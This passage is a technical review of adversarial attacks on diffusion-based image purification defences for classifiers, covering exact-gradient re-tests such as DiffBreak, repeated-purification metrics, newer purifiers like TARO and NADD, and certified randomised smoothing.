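The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their full-gradient attack, with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and five deterministic denoising steps for both purifiers. ADBM and the adversarially trained model in the last row were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Li and colleagues tested the adversarially trained model with AutoAttack instead. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values.

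| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Best adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |

ADBM improves on DiffPure by 2.5 to 5.5 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. It remains 23 points behind adversarial training on the attack both were prepared for, but does far better on the others. In this test, DiffPure therefore kept its main advantage, protection against unexpected attacks, but lost its lead under ℓ∞ attacks.

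DiffPure and ADBM both protected a vision transformer less well than a WideResNet-28-10. Under the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy with DiffPure was 25.0% for the transformer and 42.4% for the WideResNet, while with ADBM it was 30.9% and 45.3%. DiffAttack had found no such gap on ImageNet, so the difference may be particular to these models. Li and colleagues also tested two attacks they call patch-like, but neither is an adversarial patch. One spreads a limited change over the whole image in blocks, and the other alters colours.

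Both purifiers kept about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four black-box attacks, including one that transferred images from another model. But the attacker computed those images on the undefended classifier, ignoring the purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the attacker knew the classifier but also had no access to DiffPure. The attacker used the three-step purifier in its place and fooled DiffPure on 63.6% of images. Keeping the purifier secret therefore gives little protection against someone who knows the classifier and can run another diffusion purifier.

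## DiffBreak, an attack with exact gradients and repeated purification

The first re-tests of DiffPure mostly judged each attacked image by a single purification. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) objected to this and found errors in code meant to compute exact gradients. Its attacks, like those in the earlier re-tests, altered the whole image rather than a patch. One of the classifiers attacked was the vision transformer DeiT-S.

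### Errors in the gradient code

Kang, Song and Li had saved memory by storing the image after each denoising step and recomputing the steps one at a time during backpropagation. The resulting gradient is exact only if every recomputed step matches the original, and Kassis and colleagues found that in existing code the steps often didn't match.

One error came from rounding the time variable in two different ways. The software that solves the reverse equation converts the starting time to its own number format before subtracting each step, but the code that recomputed the steps used ordinary floating-point numbers, so the two times drifted apart. On one CIFAR-10 image, the error exceeded 90% of the correct gradient's length once t* reached 0.03, and was 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1. Kassis and colleagues infer that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one. But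 two gradients of equal length at right angles would differ by 141% of that length. A faulty gradient close to zero would also give an error of 100%, and either kind would be of little use to an attacker.

Another error affected purifiers such as GDMP, which pull the image towards the input at every denoising step. The attacker's changes affect the output through both the noised starting image and this guidance, but earlier code computed gradients only through the starting image. The guidance is the gradient of the distance between the current image and the input, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation software discards by default. In a test on GDMP, the resulting error was many times the length of the correct gradient.

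Wang, Fu and colleagues' code for *DiffHammer* (2024) had a different problem. They intended to use Lee and Kim's surrogate process, which takes fewer and larger denoising steps. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code instead ran the purifier with small steps, then computed gradients from the stored images as if the steps had been twice as large. The resulting error in the gradient was about as large as the correct gradient itself.

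Averaging over too few random purifications also made gradients noisy. Most attackers used 10 to 20, but repeated gradient estimates kept getting closer to each other until about 64.

### Storing and recomputing the denoising steps

DiffGrad, the replacement that Kassis and colleagues wrote, keeps the scheme of storing images and recomputing steps. Along with the images, it saves a seed that can regenerate the random noise. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image after a given step. DiffGrad recomputes that step from the stored image x, with the same noise and the same time value, to get the result x′, and forms the number

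s = Σ x′ · g, summed over all pixel values, with g held fixed

By the chain rule, the derivative of s with respect to x is (∂x′/∂x)ᵀ g, which becomes the new g for the preceding step. Once DiffGrad reaches the noised image, it multiplies g by √α, the factor by which noising reduced the input's contrast. For a guided purifier, it also differentiates s with respect to the guide at every step and adds the results to the total gradient.

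Kassis and colleagues checked that each recomputed image was identical to the stored one. DiffGrad can also purify many copies in parallel, which let them average over 128 draws on CIFAR-10.

DiffBreak's first test kept the old rule of one purification per attacked image, to isolate the effect of the gradients. DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 had 48.05% robust accuracy after ten steps of AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* had reported 62.11% using gradients meant to be exact. Purifying the final image 20 times and counting any error as a successful attack lowered these figures to 30.86% and 56.25% respectively, which widened the gap.

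The errors therefore explain why some supposedly exact attacks looked weak. Correct exact gradients improve much less on a good approximation than on those faulty attacks. Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients had already reduced accuracy with a single purification to 46.84%, though with more attack steps. Kassis and colleagues compared the two methods directly against a defence that took a majority vote over ten purifications. Accuracy was 43.75% under surrogate gradients and 39.45% under exact ones. They call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, but the difference is 11 images out of 256.

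### Why one purification cannot measure a random defence

Because DiffPure's output varies from run to run, an attacker who needs only one success, for example to get past a face-recognition login, can submit the same image again and again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor. If a purification leads to the correct label with probability p, then N independent purifications all do so with probability pᴺ. For an image that fails 10% of the time, ten tries give

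1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

so the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one error. A test with one purification would usually count this image as robust.

Testing more images with one purification each doesn't show how well a defence withstands repeated tries. Suppose a defence scores 50% on such a test. If half the images always fail and the rest never do, it still scores 50% when each image must survive ten tries. But if every image fails half the time, it scores only about 0.1%.

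Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore purify each image N times and report the *worst-case robustness*, which is the share of images with no errors at all:

worst-case robustness = 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

S is the number of images, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the classifier mislabels purification i of image j and 0 otherwise. The DiffBreak paper proves that an unbiased estimate of robustness against M submissions requires at least M purifications of each image. In one of its tests on DiffPure, the classifier mislabelled 46.3% of the attacked images after some purifications but not others.

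Purification also causes errors when there is no attack. DiffPure's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.98%, but when each image was purified ten times, only 76.56% of images were classified correctly all ten times (the worst case). If every image had the same chance of failing, this figure would have been about 39%, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of difficult images. On CIFAR-100, which has finer categories, the average was 53.18% and the worst case 26.52%.

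Using the same noise every time is one way to prevent repeated tries. Lucas and colleagues recommend this, and found that DiffPure kept 67% robust accuracy with fixed noise, compared with 88% with fresh noise. The 67% is probably far too high, because they attacked with DiffPure's published code, whose approximate gradients later proved weak. They also describe the initial noise as the defence's only random part, but DiffPure also adds noise at every denoising step. Liu and Wei fixed all the noise, used better gradients, and measured 23.7%.

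Kassis and colleagues propose a *majority vote* instead. The defender purifies the image K times, classifies every copy and returns the commonest label:

MV(x) = mode{ f(x̂₁), …, f(x̂_K) }

where f is the classifier and x̂₁ to x̂_K are the purified copies. For the image that fails 10% of the time, at least five of ten copies would have to fail for the vote to go wrong, which has a probability of about 0.2%. To beat the vote reliably, an attacker needs a perturbation that fools the classifier on most purifications. The vote offers no protection once that happens, because it then returns the wrong label more reliably than a single purification would.

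Kassis and colleagues say in their conference slides that single-purification tests overstate robustness and worst-case tests understate it, so they prefer the majority vote. Liu and Wei say that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests. The right measure depends on the application. The worst case is the right one for a defender who purifies once and allows unlimited attempts, while the majority vote measures a different defence that needs more computation.

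### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main tests ran AutoAttack with exact gradients for up to 100 steps. Each test purified ten copies of the image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy.

| Images, classifier and budget | One purification, no attack | Worst case, attacked | Majority vote, no attack | Majority vote, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, 8/255 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.02% | 39.45% |
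| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, 4/255 | 73.63% | 21.09% | 77.34% | 32.81% |

Each result comes from 256 images, and Kassis and colleagues give no error bars. Sampling error alone is about six points in either direction for the majority-vote figures under attack. DeiT-S is nine points more robust than the convolutional network in the worst case, but its lead under the majority vote is only three points, or eight images. The vote therefore gives no clear evidence that purification protects the transformer better or worse than the convolutional network. A majority vote over eight purifications also does no better than adversarial training, which gave DeiT-S 35.5% robust accuracy at the same budget in tests by Bai and colleagues, with no purifier and a single run of the classifier.

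The worst-case figures need care, because the test purifies new copies of the image at every step of the attack and stops at the first error. Over 100 steps, this can mean 1,000 purifications of a CIFAR-10 image. An image misclassified after one purification in 300, on average, would have a 96% chance of at least one error in 1,000. The test also counts a success that depended on one draw of noise, which the deployed defence may never repeat. An attacker limited to ten submissions would probably succeed less often than the 17.19% figure suggests. The comparison with 89.06% is also unfair, since that figure allows only one purification per image. A better baseline would purify unattacked images as many times as attacked ones, but Kassis and colleagues don't report one.

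Repetition can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, though. Worst-case accuracy stayed at about 17% when the number of copies per step rose from 10 to 128, so the images that survived must fail very rarely. Accuracy also fell by more than half under the majority vote, where occasional errors have little effect.

Voting over more purified copies helps the defender. With 128 copies, DiffPure kept 47.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker also averaged gradients over 128 draws. Purifying 128 copies took 26.5 seconds on an A100 graphics card, compared with 6.5 seconds for ten and 5.3 seconds for one. On ImageNet, eight copies took about 25 seconds and were the most that fitted in the card's memory.

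### Whether special attacks still help

DiffHammer is designed to avoid a problem with averaging gradients over random purifications. If some purifications fail under one perturbation and the rest under a very different one, the average may point towards a perturbation that works on neither group. At every step, DiffHammer estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images and passes the result back through a single representative purification. Passing gradients back through every purification instead lowered DiffPure's worst-case robustness by only 1.2 points more and took about ten times the computation.

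The next table compares Wang, Fu and colleagues' published results with those from the same kinds of attack using DiffGrad. All results are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16.

| Attack | Worst case, published | Worst case, DiffGrad | Majority vote, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 31.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

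The published figure for the ordinary attack comes from PGD. Kassis and colleagues quote it as 36.91%, but Wang, Fu and colleagues give that number for GDMP, so the two figures seem to be swapped. The published tests also used different images and 150 steps, so better gradients may not account for all of the improvement.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that the special attacks offer no advantage once the gradients are correct. The majority-vote results support this for DiffPure, and on GDMP DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy instead of 16.80%. They attribute the worst-case differences to random variation, but DiffHammer's seven-point lead there is 18 images, more than sampling error would usually produce. The lead would also fit DiffHammer's design, which is meant to find weaknesses shared by only some purifications. DiffAttack's extra loss made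 the attack weaker on DeiT-S, where majority-vote accuracy was 42.2% instead of 32.8%.

### What the theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. It states that an ordinary gradient attack works by "modifying the parameters" of the diffusion network, which then generates adversarial images. This counters an argument defenders often make, that the diffusion model has learned what natural images look like, so its output will be natural and the attack will disappear.

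Taken literally, this is wrong, because DiffPure uses the same parameters (the network's weights) for every image, attacked or not. According to the proof sketch itself, the attack does not change them explicitly. The attacker changes the input, which alters the network's first output. That output becomes part of the input to the next step, so the change affects every later output too.

The proof considers the whole path of images τ from the noised input to the purified result. Let p(τ|x) be the probability of that path for input x, and let F(τ) be the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels at the end of it. The attacker wants to raise the average error

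Q(x) = ∫ F(τ) p(τ|x) dτ

Differentiating with respect to the input gives

∇Q(x) = ∫ F(τ) ∇ₓp(τ|x) dτ

For any given path, F(τ) is a fixed number, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities of the paths. This is the basis for the claim that the attack targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier. These probabilities are hard to differentiate directly, but the same gradient has another form. If w stands for all the random noise, the path is a function of x and w, and

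∇Q(x) = E_w[ ∇ₓF(τ(x, w)) ]

An ordinary attack estimates this average by purifying several copies and differentiating through both the purifier and the classifier. The two expressions are equal if the functions are smooth enough.

The identity is correct, but it isn't specific to diffusion models. The same derivation applies to a "purifier" that contains no network and only adds random noise to the image. In that case, its first form would suggest that the attack targets the noise rather than the classifier. The component that the attack appears to target therefore depends on how one writes the gradient.

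The theorem implies that an attacker needs no special loss to influence the purifier, because exact gradients, averaged over enough draws, already point in the direction that raises the expected error of the whole system. It doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. If a purifier returned the same grey square for every input, the theorem would still hold, but the gradient would be zero and the attacker could change nothing. A special loss could still help in practice, since an optimiser with noisy gradients and a limited number of steps may miss perturbations that another method finds.

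The case against purification therefore depends on the experiments. Kassis and colleagues are right that a diffusion network is a learned model with exploitable errors, so training on natural images doesn't guarantee a natural output. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports this, finding that purifiers usually weaken a perturbation by smoothing or redirecting it and seldom restore the original image. DiffGrad's gradient covers every input pixel, so an attacker could also use it to optimise an adversarial patch through DiffPure, but Kassis and colleagues didn't try this.

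### The MimicDiffusion re-test

The clearest example of a misleading test involves *MimicDiffusion* (Song and Lai, 2023), a purifier designed to keep the attacked image out of the diffusion process. Unlike DiffPure, it starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the middle part of the process, so that the result shows the same object.

The guide still contains the attacker's changes. To limit their effect, Song and Lai measure the distance to the guide by adding up the absolute differences between pixel values. The derivative of an absolute difference is +1 or −1, depending only on which value is larger. If a generated value differs from the clean value by more than the attacker can change a pixel, the attacked image therefore guides it in the same direction as the clean image would. If the difference is smaller, the directions can differ, so Song and Lai add a second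 guide based on enlarged versions of the images.

MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 93.32% on clean images. A drop of less than one point should raise suspicion, since DiffPure lost 18 points in its own developers' test. Kassis and colleagues attribute the result to missing gradients. The input affects MimicDiffusion's output only through the guidance, so software that discards second derivatives leaves the attacker without a gradient.

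They repeated the test with DiffGrad, using 128 draws for the gradients and 128 purified copies for the evaluation.

| Classifier | Reported by Song and Lai | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.53% | 4.30% | 27.73% |

(For the larger network, Kassis and colleagues quote 92.26%, which is the result under an ℓ2 attack.)

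The drop from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects both a better attack and a much stricter way of counting failures. A process that starts from pure noise may well produce an occasional error on almost any image if it runs thousands of times. The majority vote is more informative because scattered errors can't bring it down to 26%. DiffPure kept 47.7% on the larger network with the same number of copies, so the design that had looked far more robust was weaker.

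Missing second derivatives may not be the full explanation, however. In Song and Lai's formula, the input affects the guidance only through signs. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so even an exact gradient of the formula would be zero. Since the attack evidently found useful directions, the code that Kassis and colleagues tested probably used smoother guidance than the formula describes.

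### Low-frequency changes and the perceptual limit

With majority voting, DiffPure still had 30% to 48% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. Kassis and colleagues suggest that the purifier's noise easily hides these attacks because they change each pixel sharply relative to its neighbours. They therefore designed an attack that makes smooth changes over groups of pixels.

The idea came from UnMarker, an attack by Kassis and Hengartner that removes hidden watermarks from images. As *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) explains, some watermarks lie in an image's low frequencies, and changing individual pixels either fails to remove them or visibly damages the image. UnMarker instead changes neighbouring pixels together, using filters that it optimises for each image.

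An ordinary blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The attack instead learns separate weights for each pixel. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A further factor reduces the weight of neighbours with a very different colour, which protects the edges of objects. On CIFAR-10, the attack chains four such filters, ranging from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels.

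The attacker first adds a change δ to the image x and then passes the result through the filters, written together as G:

x′ = G(x + δ)

The attack adjusts δ and the filter weights at the same time to minimise

m(x′) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 )

The first term, m, is the classifier's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label, computed on purified copies. It becomes negative when the classifier makes a mistake. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the internal features of a neural network. The second term is zero if this difference is at most 0.05. Otherwise it is very large, because c is 10,000 on ImageNet and 100 million on CIFAR-10. The attack starts with δ = 0 and filters that leave the image unchanged, and it discards any result that exceeds the limit.

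With a majority vote over 128 copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was as follows.

| Images and classifier | No attack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.54% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 0.00% |

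GDMP's robust accuracy was below 0.4% in every test. Even with only 256 images, a result of zero makes a true robust accuracy above about 1% unlikely. Adversarial training didn't help either. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 0.78% on CIFAR-10.

We would expect smooth changes to survive purification. In the one-dimensional example from the analysis of DiffPure, the purifier at its ImageNet setting removes nearly all of a fine pattern but keeps about 79% of a change along a direction in which natural images vary a lot (σ = 1).

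These results are not comparable with those for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or 8/255. LPIPS limits how different the image looks overall but not how much any one pixel can change, so the attack may change individual pixels more than ℓ∞ attacks can. The fall from 32.81% to 0% on DeiT-S therefore reflects a different set of allowed images as well as a better choice of pattern. Kassis and colleagues also don't report how an adversarially trained classifier without a purifier would do under this attack, so it is unclear how much of the failure is specific to purification.

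The limit of 0.05 comes from earlier work on watermarks and image matching. Kassis and colleagues support it with sample pictures, but they did not run a new study to test whether people would notice the changes. They did reject another attack, StAdv, because it defeated the same defences only by visibly damaging ImageNet pictures.

A second group has reproduced the main result on a small scale. *TARO* (2026) ran the low-frequency attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images in three trials. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a purifier with a single denoising step. Two later purifiers in the same test reportedly resisted the attack much better.

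## Later purifiers and certified guarantees

Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack brought DiffPure's accuracy close to zero even when the defender took a majority vote. Some developers have responded with purifiers that use the diffusion model differently. Others now prove that no change below a stated size can alter the label, instead of testing against particular attacks.

### Purification by optimisation

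DiffPure passes every image through the same fixed process. An optimisation-based purifier instead treats the pixel values as unknowns and adjusts them step by step until the diffusion model finds the image probable. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, added a second criterion. Their purifier, AAOpt, minimises

L(x) = −log p(x) − λ log p_pert(x − xₐ)

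Here xₐ is the image the system receives and x is the current estimate of the clean image. The first term is low when x resembles a natural image. The second is low when the difference between x and xₐ resembles an adversarial perturbation, which helps keep the purifier from removing real detail. AAOpt computes the second term with a separate model trained on perturbations from generated attacks. It therefore loses part of DiffPure's main advantage, that training requires no attacks. A perturbation model trained on faint changes would presumably assign a very low probability to the difference left by a patch.

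*TARO*, which the same two researchers published in May 2026, needs no perturbation model. At each step it adds noise to the current image at several levels and denoises every noisy copy once. Light noise preserves detail but may leave some of the attack, while heavy noise hides more of both. Let u₁ be the estimate from the lightest noise and u_K the one from the heaviest. TARO combines them into a target:

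x_target = u_K + Σⱼ γ^(K−j) (uⱼ − uⱼ₊₁), summed over j from 1 to K − 1

The optimiser then moves x slightly towards the target by reducing ‖x_target − x‖², with the target held fixed. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, it does this 20 times.

With two noise levels, the target is u₂ + γ(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ is the light-noise estimate and u₂ is the heavy-noise estimate. The main tests used γ = 1.4, which gives 1.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. If u₁ is 0.60 for a pixel and u₂ is 0.50, the target is 0.64. The heavy-noise estimate has a negative weight here, so the target is farther from it than the light-noise estimate is, although Wesego and Rooshenas describe the heavy-noise estimate as a source of robust overall structure.

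Their ablation suggests that the second noise level contributes little against ℓ∞ attacks. At γ = 1, the heavy-noise estimate cancels out, leaving a single-level purifier with 85.9% robust accuracy. The best setting, γ = 1.5, reached 87.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between trials. The second level helped more against ℓ2 attacks, raising accuracy from 63.4% to 72.9% at γ = 2.

### TARO under stronger attacks

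The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. The hybrid adds AAOpt's perturbation model to TARO. The first three attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | AAOpt | TARO, two noise levels | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.53% | 93.41% | 92.61% |
| PGD with EOT, approximate gradient | 85.12% | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| BPDA with EOT | 91.36% | 88.90% | 92.49% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, full gradient | 85.54% | 71.09% | 87.50% |
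| Low-frequency attack | 85.41% | not reported | 90.10% |

The PGD attack approximates the gradient of the whole purification by that of a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas differentiated through all the steps, TARO's accuracy fell by 17 points to 71.09%. An older purifier that optimises with one noise level scored 74.22% in the same test. The test used only 128 images, too few to separate these two results, but TARO no longer had the lead of more than 20 points that it held under the PGD attack. TARO's true accuracy may be lower still, because the full-gradient test used AutoAttack, which was weaker than PGD when Lee and Kim compared the two on DiffPure. *TARO* reports no PGD test with full gradients.

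The ℓ2 results also suggest that the main test was too weak. TARO's accuracy was only 69.21% against changes of ℓ2 length 0.5, well below its 88.27% under the ℓ∞ attack. Yet the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, while a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only about two grey levels. Unless the successful ℓ2 perturbations were concentrated on a few pixels, many would nearly fit inside the ℓ∞ budget, so the ℓ∞ attack should have found something at least as harmful. DiffPure's results follow the expected order, with 51.25% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 82.11% under ℓ2.

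Penalising disagreement between the noise levels raised TARO's ℓ2 accuracy to 88.99%. The penalty also makes each purification step depend on derivatives of the denoising network, so an exact attack needs second derivatives. Wesego and Rooshenas did not test this version with full gradients.

They exposed such an omission in another defence, CLIPure, which purifies an image by optimising it using the representations of the vision-language model CLIP. If a purification step is z′ = z − η∇L(z), its derivative is I − η∇²L(z). Software that discards second derivatives reduces this to I, so the attacker's gradient omits the purifier's response to changes in the image. Restoring the missing terms reduced the reported robust accuracies of CLIPure's two versions from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%.

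The hybrid and AAOpt held up much better than plain TARO under the full-gradient attack. Their results differ by only two or three images out of 128, so AAOpt's perturbation model seems to supply most of the robustness. The attack's gradients may be incomplete, however, because the formulas for both methods treat the networks' outputs as constants during purification, and an attack that did the same would miss the networks' response. Removing this shortcut lowered accuracy by only one to two points, but that check used the approximate PGD attack rather than the full-gradient one.

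In the small low-frequency test, where a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%, the hybrid got 173 of 192 results right (64 images in three trials) and AAOpt got 164. This is enough data to show that both beat DiffPure, but not that the hybrid beats AAOpt. The attack averaged over 20 random draws for 100 steps, but *TARO* does not specify whether its gradients covered the whole purification. Low-frequency images made against DiffPure did not transfer to the hybrid, which scored 94.7% on them. These images must therefore still contain enough of the object for a classifier to recognise it.

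All these figures come from the methods' own developers, and the classifiers were convolutional. The defence also averages over 20 purified copies, which adds computation, although five optimisation steps on 128 small images take only 1.4 seconds. None of the tests used a patch. *NAPPure* (2025) is more relevant to patch attacks because it represents the attacker's change as a blur, a distortion or a patch covering part of the image, as well as an added perturbation.

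### NADD and the limits of adding more noise

*NADD*, published in January 2026, tries to avoid the trade-off between hiding the attack and preserving the image. It adds very heavy noise and then pulls the result back towards the input. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16. Relative to the image, that is nearly 50 times as much as DiffPure adds, and it leaves nothing recognisable.

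Each denoising step therefore mixes in a copy of the input. After rearrangement, the rule is

xᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) dᵢ + wᵢ (x₀ + u)

where dᵢ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, x₀ is the image received, and u is a shift in a random direction with a length between 0.75 and 1. The shift should keep the output close to the input without reproducing the attack. The weight wᵢ falls slowly with the noise level and drops to zero once that level reaches 0.585.

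With the published settings, the weight wᵢ stays above 0.86 until the correction stops, assuming the diffusion model's top noise level is the usual 80. Each corrected step then keeps less than 14% of the denoised image and takes the rest from the input, which still contains the attack. Little of the initial noise can be left after a few such steps. Most of the purification probably happens after the correction stops, when the network smooths the image as if its noise level were 0.585.

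The ablations on CIFAR-10 are largely consistent with this interpretation. When the correction continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attack. Stopping earlier raised robust accuracy at first but lowered accuracy on clean images. The trade-off therefore remains, but it now depends mainly on when the correction stops. Raising the initial noise to 16 did increase robust accuracy, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images.

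The method comes with a theorem that the output keeps a minimum distance from the input. For a 38-step process, the theorem applies only if that distance is below about 0.005, but the experiments set it to 0.75.

Under 200 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, NADD kept 59.52% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10. Lee and Kim's repeated purifier kept 55.82%, and the best adversarially trained model in the comparison kept 66.01%. Under AutoAttack, NADD kept 71.09%, more than 11 points above its PGD result, so AutoAttack again overestimated the robustness of a random defence. This affects the headline claim of a record 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, which was also measured with AutoAttack. The adversarially trained models that NADD beat on ImageNet all date from 2021 or earlier.

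NADD has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.08 seconds to purify an ImageNet image, compared with 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's method. *NADD* reports no low-frequency test and leaves attacks tailored to its correction step for future work.

### A guarantee from votes over noisy copies

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change its answer. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a proof with almost the same components as DiffPure. It uses *denoised smoothing*, a form of randomised smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, denoises each copy in one step, classifies them, and takes a majority vote.

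Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the correct label, where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the centre of the noise by the same amount. The old and new noise distributions overlap, which limits how far p can fall. In the worst case, the errors fill one whole side of a plane perpendicular to δ, and the probability drops to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

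where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the correct label keeps its majority, as long as

‖δ‖ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified ℓ2 radius. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.64 if p is 0.9 and 1.16 if p is 0.99. The guarantee holds for any network and any search method, so an attacker with better gradients can't break it. It requires p to exceed 0.5, a condition that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also states.

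Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender counts votes and uses a cautious lower estimate. If all 10,000 votes agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, the largest that any image can receive from that many votes.

Smoothing adds noise without scaling the image, whereas the diffusion model is trained on noisy images in which the original is scaled by √α, with α as in DiffPure's noising formula. To use the model in this scheme, the defender picks the diffusion time at which (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α before denoising.

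Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the defence labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Carlini and colleagues measured it using BEiT, a large vision transformer, on 1,000 ImageNet images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
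| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the guarantee cannot extend beyond a radius of 3.2σ. More noise extends it to larger radii but lowers accuracy at every smaller one. The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result, and neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed retraining.

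On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer scored 63.0% at radius 0.5, against 55.7% for a WideResNet. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the transformer handling denoised images better. The transformer was also trained on more data, and the gap shrank to 1.7 points (65.5% against 63.8%) after both networks were trained on denoised images.

One denoising step worked better than the full random process, which tends to add details that belong to another object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also notes that extra denoising steps add variance. However, a deterministic process with several steps beat a single step on CIFAR-10, raising the WideResNet's clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it required 35 times as many runs of the diffusion network.

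Certification is slow mainly because it needs many votes. Each CIFAR-10 certificate used 100,000 noisy copies, which would take about two minutes at the reported 825 images per second. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At 1.5 seconds for each image, 10,000 votes would take more than four hours, but if the figure covers a whole batch, they would take about eight minutes. A defender who only wants a label can use far fewer votes.

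Later methods have improved the certificates at larger radii. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classifies several slightly noisy versions of each purified image. It raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adapts the classifier to the errors the denoiser introduces.

### Why an ℓ2 certificate does not cover patches

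An adversarial patch the size of one grid patch contains 768 values. If the attacker moves each by half its range, the change has length

0.5 × √768 ≈ 13.9

This is more than four times the largest radius in the table. Even if all 10,000 votes agreed, the defender would need σ of at least 4.3 to certify it. That is over four times the full range of a pixel, and accuracy had already fallen to 60% at σ = 1. Using 100,000 votes would raise the limit only from 3.2σ to 3.8σ. For a 50 × 50 patch changed by the same amount, the change has a length of 43.

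The certificate does cover faint patches. If every value in one grid patch changes by up to eight grey levels, the perturbation has a length of at most 0.87, so the 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 holds against any such patch in any position, including those made by Mild Patch-Fool. At radius 3.0 the limit rises to about 28 grey levels, but only 13.1% of images have a certificate that large.

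### Certified defences that mask the image

Certificates for strong patches use the patch's limited area instead of its length. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, which uses two rounds of masking to check whether the label changes when parts of the image are covered. The defender first sets the largest patch size to defend against, then chooses a set of masks so that, wherever a patch of that size is, at least one mask covers it completely.

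In the first round, the defence classifies the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. If a minority label stays the same under all these second masks, the defence returns it. If no minority label does, it returns the majority label.

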